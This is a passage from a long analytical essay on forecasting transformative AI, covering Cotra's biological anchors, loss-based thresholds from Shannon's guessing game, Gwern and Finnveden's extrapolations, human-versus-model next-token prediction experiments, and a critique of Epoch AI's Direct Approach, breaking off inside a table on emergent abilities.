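Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model, halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra then lengthened the halving time, because researchers can optimize directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. This adjustment accounts for just under a third of her error on algorithmic progress. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice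 of task, since matching AlexNet had become easy and progress at the frontier was faster.

The measured factor of 3.0 is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for language models works out to between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that part of the measured gain may depend on growing budgets.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that includes AI systems speeding up AI research. It moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the result was about 2030.

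That correction changes the growth rate but does not test the threshold. The table shows that the threshold matters little when growth is this fast. It starts from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes each growth rate stays constant.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 2034 | 2028 |
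| Genome | 10.5 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, the thresholds from the short-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor give dates less than ten years apart, although they differ by a factor of ten billion. The later dates should be later still, because budgets can't keep growing this fast. Reaching the evolution anchor in 2037 would take a training run about five billion times the size of GPT-3's. But such a wide range of thresholds gives a date near 2030 that the date's agreement with other current forecasts is very little evidence for any of them.

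Some readers had noticed the weakness much earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as single fixed values. By that year Cotra had brought her own median forecast forward to 2040.

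### The dispute over Alexander's verdict

Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was mostly sound but that one bad estimate made its forecast date wrong. He notes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's output, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He acknowledges that this may have been luck.

A writer on the forum LessWrong replies that averaging helps only if the process that produced the estimates is sound. Suppose an economist's growth forecast gave 10% to the Second Coming and 10% to a gift of alien technology. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. The writer thinks the nematodes in Cotra's model are a similar reason for distrust. The criticism is fair when the average is treated as confirmation of the middle anchors, but less fair to the evolution anchor, which mainly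 serves as a very high estimate of what might be needed, and which Cotra thought researchers could improve on.

They also disagree about whether AI has gone through the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Around 2024, developers began to get large gains by letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander considers this change in the trend too small to count as a new paradigm. The rejoinder is that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

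The rejoinder is right that some of the progress came from a quantity missing from Cotra's model, which counts only training compute. But developers still train large neural networks by gradient descent, the method whose compute requirements she was estimating. The change is much smaller than the shift from hand-written chess programs to deep learning, Yudkowsky's example of a paradigm shift. His broader claim that Cotra's dates were too late now looks right, though mostly because the existing approach improved faster than she expected.

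### Evidence about the threshold

Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by METR's measurements many that take hours. This confuses Cotra's horizon, the amount of experience in each training example, with METR's, the length of the tasks a trained system can complete. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next token, which has a horizon of a second or less. If that training is most of what a model needs to complete tasks lasting hours, it supports short horizons. Several researchers had told Cotra they thought it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would take up most of the training computation. But developers have since added training on longer problems, so nobody knows the effective horizon of today's systems.

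The comparison between parameters and synapses looks worse. In 2020 Cotra judged that AI models should be somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, and that this roughly matched what people observed. A mouse has about 10¹² synapses. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, fewer than half as many, yet with a persona it passed for human about half the time in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats. A mouse can find food and escape predators, which Llama can't, so the two are hard to rank. But a network can evidently match people at some language tasks with far fewer parameters than the human brain has synapses, which supports Yudkowsky's point that machines use computation differently.

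The anchors can be tested directly only once effective compute reaches them. On the straight line in the table, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2025, and economic growth has not increased tenfold. This is only modest evidence against that anchor, which had a wide spread and just 5% of the weight. In 2028 the same line reaches the short-horizon anchor, which requires the least compute of the anchors based on a brain-sized network.

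## Human-level word prediction as a threshold on the loss curve

Cotra's threshold depends on a guess about how much computing a brain does. A forecaster can avoid that guess by measuring how well people predict text and finding where the loss curve reaches the same level. The bridge assumption is that a model that predicts text as well as a person also has a person's general intelligence. Matt Mahoney states in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that predicting text as well as a human is equivalent to solving the problem of artificial intelligence.

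### Shannon's guessing game

The best-known figures for how well people predict text come from Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon had a subject guess a text one character at a time, where each character was one of the 26 letters or a space. After a wrong guess the subject tried again, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. In samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, a subject who knew the preceding 100 characters guessed the next one on the first try 80 times out of 100.

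Shannon wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve. The guesses showed how the subject ranked the characters but not how confident the subject was, so he could only calculate bounds. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, then:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound is the loss of a predictor that copies the subject's ranking and always gives the first choice a probability of q₁, the second q₂, and so on. The lower bound describes the most predictable text that would fit the same guesses. With 100 characters known, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character. (A bit is 0.69 nats.)

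Later estimates mostly fall in or near this range. Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character, which shows how confident they are as well as how they rank the options, and got about 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney's simulations of the guessing game suggested an entropy of 1.1 bits or less. Shannon thought that seeing more than about 100 preceding characters would help little, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds structure in text over much longer distances, so the entropy also depends on how much of the text the predictor has seen.

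Only the upper part of Shannon's range is useful as a measure of how well people predict text. The lower end, 0.6, is a limit on how predictable the text could be, and nobody in the experiment achieved it. Forecasters have nevertheless used figures near 0.6 as the human level.

### Gwern's estimate of the remaining gap

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that the last improvements in loss matter most. A model first learns spelling and common phrases, which lowers the loss a lot, but what it learns later lowers the loss very little. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in a story has died lowers it by less than 0.0001 bits. A model that matched human performance would therefore have to reason about everything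 that people reason about when they read.

In a footnote, Gwern estimated how much compute human-level word prediction would take, using a scaling law fitted to OpenAI's models, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice a person's loss, so the human loss would be about 0.86. By the formula, reaching 0.86 would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

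Gwern then gave two dates:

- If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, developers would get there in 2027.
- If the budget stayed at $1 billion and the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, they would get there in 2038. In 2020 the same run would have cost roughly $10 trillion.

Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and its figure for human performance is very weak. That figure came partly from a human score that OpenAI had published, without a source, for a test in which readers supply the last word of a passage. Because the loss curve is so flat, the forecast depends almost entirely on the guess about human performance. The table applies Gwern's formula to three such guesses, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year from 2020, the rate Epoch AI has measured.

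| Human loss as a share of GPT-3's | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 4,700 times | 2025 |
| One half | 1.9 million times | 2029 |
| One third | 8.7 billion times | 2034 |

The units are also a problem. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is in nats per token, and a token averages about four characters, so the loss was about 0.62 bits per character, already better than the human figure of 0.7 in the same essay. The target of 0.86 works out to 0.31 bits per character, about half of Shannon's lower bound, so perhaps no predictor could reach it. The comparison is rough, because Shannon's text had no punctuation and came from a single book, but it suggests that the gap measured by the 2.2 million figure may not have existed.

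The essay makes a similar mistake with GPT-2, giving its loss as 3.3, which is in bits. In nats it was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter between GPT-2 and GPT-3, rather than halving as Gwern described.

The 2027 date also depended on faster growth than has occurred. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, over twice the measured rate. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, that will be little evidence that this calculation was sound. Gwern's broader prediction, that larger models would keep gaining new abilities, has been much more accurate.

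### Reading a date directly off the trend

In *Forecasting progress in language models*, Matthew Barnett (2021) made a forecast without using compute. He collected record scores on several prediction benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and calculated when each line would cross Shannon's 0.6 bits per character. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, though one benchmark gave 2034.

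Barnett acknowledged that a model at the entropy of English would strictly be superhuman, because it would predict perfectly. He also noted that GPT-3 had already beaten Shannon's upper figure, which didn't surprise him, since understanding English well doesn't make people good at guessing characters. But this undercuts the label "human-level", because his lines approach the limit of predictability, and people may be far from that limit.

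He cited one other estimate, a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues that put human perplexity at about 12 per word. Perplexity restates the loss as a number of equally likely options. Shen's team expected models to need another 10 to 20 years to reach that level, or until 2027 to 2037. The team based its estimate on people's ratings of how human various sentences seemed, not on people's predictions of words. It fitted a curve to weak models and extended it far beyond the data to find the perplexity that would match the ratings of human writing.

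### Benchmark scores plotted against loss

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) uses a level of performance on tasks as its threshold, so it needs no estimate of how well people predict text. Finnveden plotted the benchmark scores of eight models from the GPT-3 paper against each model's loss, in 11 categories such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He then extended the curves to near-perfect scores and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate the compute required.

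Most categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates as the models grew. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose quickly. On a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, scores had barely begun to rise even with the full GPT-3.

Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better methods, partly offset by a shortage of data, might cut that cost tenfold, and five to ten years of falling hardware prices might reduce it to between $1 billion and $10 billion. That implies near-perfect scores between about 2025 and 2030.

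He did not equate this with human-level AI. He expected such a model to automate customer service, routine assistance and some research support, but to remain much worse than people at many important tasks. None of the benchmarks tested long-term planning or the ability to come up with original scientific ideas.

The trend has held up fairly well. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM roughly continued the earlier curves. When he added GPT-4 in 2023, only four of the benchmarks had published GPT-4 scores, and its average on them was about on trend. It did better than expected on school science questions and worse on a reading test that involves arithmetic. With only four benchmarks, all nearly saturated, the GPT-4 result is weak evidence that the trend continued.

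Finnveden's conversion from loss to compute held up less well, because Hoffmann and colleagues' work replaced the scaling law he had used. The new law makes his dates earlier but, as he pointed out, Cotra's later, because she fixed the model's size rather than its performance. In 2020 he had found that the benchmark curves approached perfect scores at about the model size Cotra expected for transformative AI, and he took this as some support for her estimate, but the new law weakens that agreement.

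### Testing people on the models' own task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) directly compared people and language models on ordinary web text, a comparison that none of these forecasts used. The passages came from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and the participants came from an AI safety laboratory and a Facebook group.

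In the first task, 60 people read random passages and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer before they moved on. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

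Some of the gap may arise because people don't normally think in tokens. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict much better than people do.

A single best guess doesn't give a loss, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In the second task, 54 people instead saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that GPT-2 small had generated. They chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the real token, then:

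h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The pairwise judgments supply the ratios, and the researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of likely tokens.

People also did worse than small models such as GPT-2 on this measure, but the result is less certain. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. It also penalizes people who are bad at expressing their confidence as a number, and some participants found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues say some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but they think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger models.

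Research on reading supports the same conclusion. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen attribute this to current models predicting upcoming words much better than readers do.

### What parity in prediction left out

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so models had probably passed people at predicting web text before Gwern and Finnveden made their forecasts. GPT-2 was plainly not human-level, since it lost track of what it was writing and could not do an ordinary office job. Two predictors can therefore have equal losses and very different abilities, so Mahoney's version of the bridge assumption is false, at least for ordinary people and average loss.

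Average loss can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that predicting one token in a hundred depends on following an argument, and that a person gives the right token a probability of 90% there while a model gives it 20%. This raises the model's average loss by only 0.015 nats per token relative to the person's. The model can offset that by giving the right token about 1.5% more probability, in relative terms, everywhere else, for example by predicting names and stock phrases better.

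Writing also requires only one sensible continuation, whereas prediction requires weighing every plausible one and accounting for quirks of style that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' broader knowledge may explain their advantage in the experiment, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

GPT-3 had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the most experienced human participants had practiced for only a few hours. Comparing them is like judging human ability at chess by testing beginners, which is a reasonable objection to calling the models superhuman. But the objection doesn't justify the threshold. If the human level depends on how long people practice an artificial game, then no particular point on the loss curve represents human intelligence.

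A better reply, close to Gwern's original argument, is that the threshold should apply only to errors that reflect a failure to reason. This is plausible and fits GPT-2 well, but the total loss of a person or a model doesn't show how much comes from such failures.

It is also unclear whether anyone could measure the difference. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist imagines that most of the abilities people associate with general intelligence lie in the last small part of the loss above the entropy of text. That part might be so small that detecting it would take far larger test sets than anyone uses. The standard error of Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the loss floor is 0.03 nats, twice the total loss that the model's poor reasoning adds in the example above. If nostalgebraist's scenario is right, a forecaster could extrapolate the loss almost perfectly and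 still be unable to say when those abilities would appear.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach sets its threshold at the point where a model's writing would become indistinguishable from a person's, rather than at people's prediction scores.

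## Epoch AI's Direct Approach from loss to a date

By the Chinchilla formula, a model's loss reaches the entropy of text only with infinite compute, so no model can reach the target that Matthew Barnett extrapolated to in 2021. A usable threshold has to be somewhat higher. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed setting it by how much text an expert would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the expert would need more text than a whole task produces, such as a full scientific paper, they count the model as able to do the task.

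Epoch AI, where both authors worked, calls this the Direct Approach. It is the purest forecast from loss because its threshold is a point on the loss curve and doesn't depend on brain size, benchmark scores or how well people predict words.

### From excess loss to a number of tokens

Suppose an ideal judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge knows exactly how likely each source was to produce each token. If a person would have chosen the next token with 30% probability and the model with 20%, that token raises the odds that a person wrote the text by a factor of 1.5.

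On a logarithmic scale, these updates are added together. Over human-written text, the average update per token equals the model's excess loss, because both are the average logarithm of the ratio between a token's true probability and the probability the model assigns it. So excess loss measures how fast evidence about the author accumulates.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way. That means odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence. The judge reaches the right verdict nine times in ten and the wrong one once, so the average net evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the length of text:

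tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / excess loss

The link between loss and detection is older than this method. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) derives a similar result for texts of a fixed length n. The best possible detector's chance of mistaking a model's text for a person's falls roughly as exp(−n × excess loss).

Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would need only seven tokens of its writing. No human reader could do that. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply by a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. They call the resulting number of tokens the model's k-performance:

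k ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / excess loss

The same idea applies to other sequences. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves to recognize a chess program's play, the program would pass for a grandmaster in almost any single game, since most games end well before that.

### A paper-length threshold worked through

Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff and got a median of 53. A human expert would then need 53 × 1.76 / 0.25, or about 375, tokens of Chinchilla's writing, a little under 300 words.

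Epoch AI chose scientific research as the transformative task and used the length of a typical paper as a guide to k. An average paper has 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. To pass as human over that length, a model can have an excess loss of at most 53 × 1.76 / 5,600, or 0.017 nats. With the original Chinchilla constants and the best split between model size and training text, reaching that loss takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 35 million times what Chinchilla used.

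That threshold is very close to the floor, and the standard error of Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor is nearly twice the excess loss that the threshold allows. Their corrected constants reduce the compute required for a paper-length k to about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the original figure. When Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, ran the corrected constants through an early version of Epoch AI's code, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044.

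The supply of text is a more basic problem. Under the original formula, the best split of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP between model size and data requires about 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, nearly 30,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. If training text ran out at 20 trillion tokens, the data term alone would stay above 0.017 nats under both versions of the formula, so no amount of compute would be enough to reach the threshold. Developers might overcome the shortage of text, but the forecast would then no longer follow from the fitted law.

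### How much depends on the staff poll

Because the loss curve is flat, cutting the excess loss tenfold takes about 3 million times the compute with the original constants. An error in the slowdown factor or in k therefore produces a much larger error in compute. The table varies one input at a time, using the ranges from Epoch AI's poll.

| Slowdown factor | k (tokens) | Allowed excess loss (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) |
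|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,600 | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 10 | 5,600 | 0.003 | 10³⁶ |
| 290 | 5,600 | 0.09 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 53 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 53 | 222,000 | 0.0004 | 5 × 10⁴¹ |

Varying the slowdown from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the staff's estimates changes the requirement by between nine and ten orders of magnitude. Varying k across its 80% interval changes it by about thirteen. Better judges make the requirement larger because the model has to write more convincingly to fool them.

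The middle of the polled range for k is about 21,000 tokens, nearly the length of four papers rather than one. With a slowdown of 53, that value implies a training requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP. If both inputs vary independently over the polled ranges, the 80% interval for training compute runs from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu criticize Cotra's model because its range of compute requirements spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own range is hardly narrower, even though their model doesn't rely on biology. They do have fewer inputs to guess, and an experiment could in principle measure the slowdown factor, whereas no experiment could measure how much computation evolution needed, which Cotra's model has to estimate.

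Changing the model's assumptions shifts its dates less than its compute estimates, but still by decades. Convergence Analysis started from a version of the model with a median of 2033. Raising the range for k tenfold, as if an AI had to stay convincing over ten papers, moved the median to 2057. Assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. Changes that favored earlier dates made little difference, because the model already accounts for transformative AI not having arrived by 2023.

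Epoch AI's description of the model also gives the constant A in the scaling law as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. The 306 may be a misprint. If the simulation uses 306, the requirement for a paper-length k falls by a factor of 2.3, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the polled inputs.

### How the median moved from 2036 to 2029

Epoch AI gets a date by comparing the requirement with projections of training spending, chip performance per dollar and improvements in methods. In mid-2023 the default settings gave a median of 2036. The current version gives a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 91% chance by 2100. Epoch AI still attributes its scaling law to Hoffmann and colleagues, so the earlier date does not come from a new measurement of loss.

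Two entries in the change log probably account for most of the difference:

- In July 2023 Epoch AI began to adjust for the fact that the method gives an upper limit. Someone may find a cheaper way to automate research than imitating researchers. The adjustment cuts the distance between the requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP to five sevenths, counted in orders of magnitude, so 10³⁵ FLOP becomes about 10³².
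- In October 2023 it raised the assumed growth in spending from between 34% and 91% a year to between 146% and 246%. The earlier range came from the trend for only the very largest training runs, and the later one from all significant runs.

A straight-line calculation reproduces the shift fairly well. The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and combines the midpoint of each spending range with 0.17 orders of magnitude a year from cheaper chips and 0.4 from better methods.

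| Requirement | Spending grows 63% a year | Spending grows 196% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ FLOP, before the adjustment | 2036 | 2033 |
| 10³² FLOP, after the adjustment | 2032 | 2030 |

The real model is more complicated and, among other things, limits the share of world output that a training run can cost. Some of the other revisions also pushed the date later. For example, until January 2024 the published curves were conditional on transformative AI arriving by 2100, and removing that condition lowered the probabilities.

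The faster spending trend has held up well. Epoch AI more recently measured a 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs, which is at the top of its revised range. But this supports the date only if the threshold is right.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute entered forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament into the mid-2023 version of the Direct Approach model. The tournament's superforecasters also supplied inputs for Cotra's model.

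| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly progress in methods (orders of magnitude) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 34% to 91% | 0.21 to 0.65 | 2036 |
| Tournament experts | 6% to 20% | 0.15 to 0.23 | 2052 |
| Superforecasters | 6% to 11% | 0.09 to 0.2 | 2065 |

Spending growth made the largest difference, closely followed by progress in methods. Both groups greatly underestimated spending, so their later dates are weak evidence against the model's date.

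With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The direct question defined transformative AI by growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, which is a harder test than having enough compute. Still, the wide gap suggests that most respondents doubted the bridge assumption as well as the pace of investment.

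The model's creators don't treat its output as their own forecast either. Besiroglu told *Time* that Epoch's researchers tended to expect slower progress than the model suggests (Henshall, 2024, *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*). In *A Proposed Method for Forecasting AI*, the blog post that presented the method, Barnett thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he expected existing models to be even worse.

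### Whether indistinguishable means competent

Barnett and Besiroglu state their bridge assumption as "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's papers contained mistakes that a good scientist's papers don't, an expert could use those mistakes to identify the model. A model that no expert can identify must therefore be at least as good as the people it imitates. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go very well in a style nobody would mistake for a person's. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the compute required, and a model might transform the economy long before it could write a whole paper that passes for a human's.

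Henshall's counterexample is Russell Crowe, who played the mathematician John Nash in a film. Nobody thinks a better performance would have made Crowe better at mathematics. Epoch's researchers reply that the analogy fails because language models acquire the ability to reason as they grow, instead of just imitating the surface of human behavior. That reply assumes much of what the premise is supposed to establish.

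A better answer is that Crowe only had to convince a cinema audience. A mathematician who asked him for new proofs would have found him out at once. Barnett and Besiroglu define the test as having an expert judge with plenty of time, which makes the premise quite plausible.

But the forecast uses a weaker judge, whose slowdown of 53 means that it in effect misses about 98% of the evidence. If the missed evidence includes whether an argument is valid, a model could pass for a scientist without being able to do science. An ideal judge would remove this worry, but a paper-length k would then require more than 10⁴² FLOP, so the forecast's near date depends on using the weaker judge.

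In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) accepts indistinguishability as a sufficient condition for ability and calls the method elegant. Several of his objections concern the model of the judge. He points out that people who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. This is a serious problem for the slowdown idea taken literally. A judge who reports 90% confidence after dividing all the evidence by 53 has seen evidence worth odds of more than 10⁵⁰ to one, and would almost never be wrong. After a few rounds of feedback, the judge would start answering sooner.

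Barnett and Besiroglu offer a second interpretation that avoids this, in which judges notice only a fraction of the evidence but weigh what they notice correctly. Sempere suspects that people also make plain errors and read some evidence as pointing the wrong way.

He also worries about models that are nearly perfect apart from a rare giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Suppose a model writes exactly like a person, except that one token in a hundred is a blunder no person would make. Its excess loss is only 0.01 nats, so with a slowdown of 53 a judge should need about 9,300 tokens to tell it from a person, which is more than a typical paper. A real reader would probably spot the first blunder, after about a hundred tokens. The slowdown can't be a constant if it depends this much on the kind of mistakes a model makes.

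### Objections about science

Readers of Barnett's post raised further problems, and he conceded much of the criticism. One reader pointed out that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model that matches the existing distribution of papers may only be good at restating what is known. Barnett replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches of text. He added that models like GPT-3.5 already produced new things, such as poems, by learning the skills behind human writing. But a new poem doesn't have to be true, so it is weak evidence that a model can make discoveries.

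Another reader objected that most science requires observing the world, which no amount of text can replace. Barnett agreed, and said the method is meant to predict when language models will reason as well as people over long sequences. He said he had assumed without argument that this would lead to transformative AI, an assumption he found questionable himself. The model's date for "transformative AI" is therefore a date for convincing long-form writing, plus an assumption that economic transformation will follow.

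The loss law was also fitted to general internet text rather than scientific papers. If developers add a lot of non-scientific text, the overall average loss might keep falling while the model's scientific ability stays the same. According to Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, Epoch's researchers answer that similar laws hold for many kinds of data and that scientific writing is probably not much harder to learn. They accept that laws fitted to scientific text would be better. The fitted law also implies that an ideal judge could identify today's models from a few tokens. The researchers consider this wrong and conclude that extrapolations to much larger models are likely to have large errors.

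The mathematics also relies on the simplifying assumption that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that a long enough sample reveals all of them. Sempere thought this reasonable but wondered whether it holds for texts that contain new discoveries. One of Barnett's readers argued that the assumption hides much of the difficulty, because what people write depends on events that never appear in the text, and that it probably makes the forecast too early.

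### The tests that were supposed to settle it

Barnett and Besiroglu's main argument for their method over Moravec's and Cotra's is that people can test it before human-level AI arrives, whereas forecasts based on biology usually predict only the final milestone. That criticism is a little unfair to Moravec, whose ladder of vision tasks gave intermediate steps. But the Direct Approach does make a numerical prediction about every language model whose excess loss is known.

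Epoch AI proposed two kinds of test. In one, volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing their stopping points with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor. Testing a single model would only set the factor's value, so any result would be consistent with the method. Testing two models could show that the method is wrong, because if the slowdown is constant, halving the excess loss should double the number of tokens people need.

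In the other test, researchers would calculate the compute needed for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then compare it with the compute programs actually took to master them. This would test the premise more directly, since strength at a game is easy to measure. It would also show what value of k a task requires. Barnett and Besiroglu consider k an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law.

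Neither test seems to have been carried out. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the method had not been tested empirically. The last entry in the change log for Epoch AI's model is from March 2024, when Epoch AI switched off the model's interactive controls. The accompanying text still says there are no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can identify a model's writing, and the slowdown factor still comes from a poll.

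The closest thing to a calibration is an informal judgment by one of Barnett's readers, who thought ChatGPT could pass for a person over the length of a tweet and probably a short blog post, but clearly not a research paper. The reader inferred a slowdown of 25 to 75 from this, and the median date moved by about a year. This is a weak measurement because it rests on one person's impression, but it is at least based on a model's output.

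In a later experiment, Jones and Bergen's interrogators could not reliably identify GPT-4.5 in five-minute chats when it had a persona, but nobody compared the interrogators with an ideal judge. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) uses language models as judges, and the strongest can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. This suggests that a slowdown of 53 is too high for the best available judges, and a lower slowdown means a later date for a model that could deceive them.

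Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which pulls their style away from ordinary human writing, so a model can be very capable and still be easy to recognize. This doesn't contradict the premise of the Direct Approach. But if capable models stay recognizable, the point when judges can no longer identify them is a poor guide to when the capability arrives. The Direct Approach would then still give an upper limit on the arrival date, but perhaps one that is decades too late.

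## Tests of whether loss predicts performance on tasks

The bridge assumption in a forecast from loss is that loss predicts scores on downstream tasks and that those scores predict general capability. Either part can be false even if the other is true.

GPT-4 is an example of a gap between test scores and general capability. It scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam and solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Yet OpenAI called it less capable than people in many real-world situations, and its rating in Codeforces programming contests was below the 5th percentile. Even with a perfect forecast of the first two scores, no one could have known whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's or a programmer's job. There is much more evidence on whether loss predicts scores than on whether scores predict general capability, though the results conflict.

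### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if large models had it and smaller ones did not, and they collected examples. In a typical case, scores stay at the level of random guessing over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then climb well above it.

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
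|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

According to Wei and colleagues, nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. If that were true of most important abilities, a forecast of loss would be of little help in predicting what a future model could do.

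### How steady improvement can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. It found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first, and the other only if the model's answer matches the right one exactly.

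Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L. If the model's loss on each answer token is ℓ, then p = e^(−ℓ), and the probability of a fully correct answer is e^(−Lℓ). In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on the answer tokens:

| Relative compute | Loss per answer token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens in a 20-token answer | 5-token answers fully right | 20-token answers fully right |
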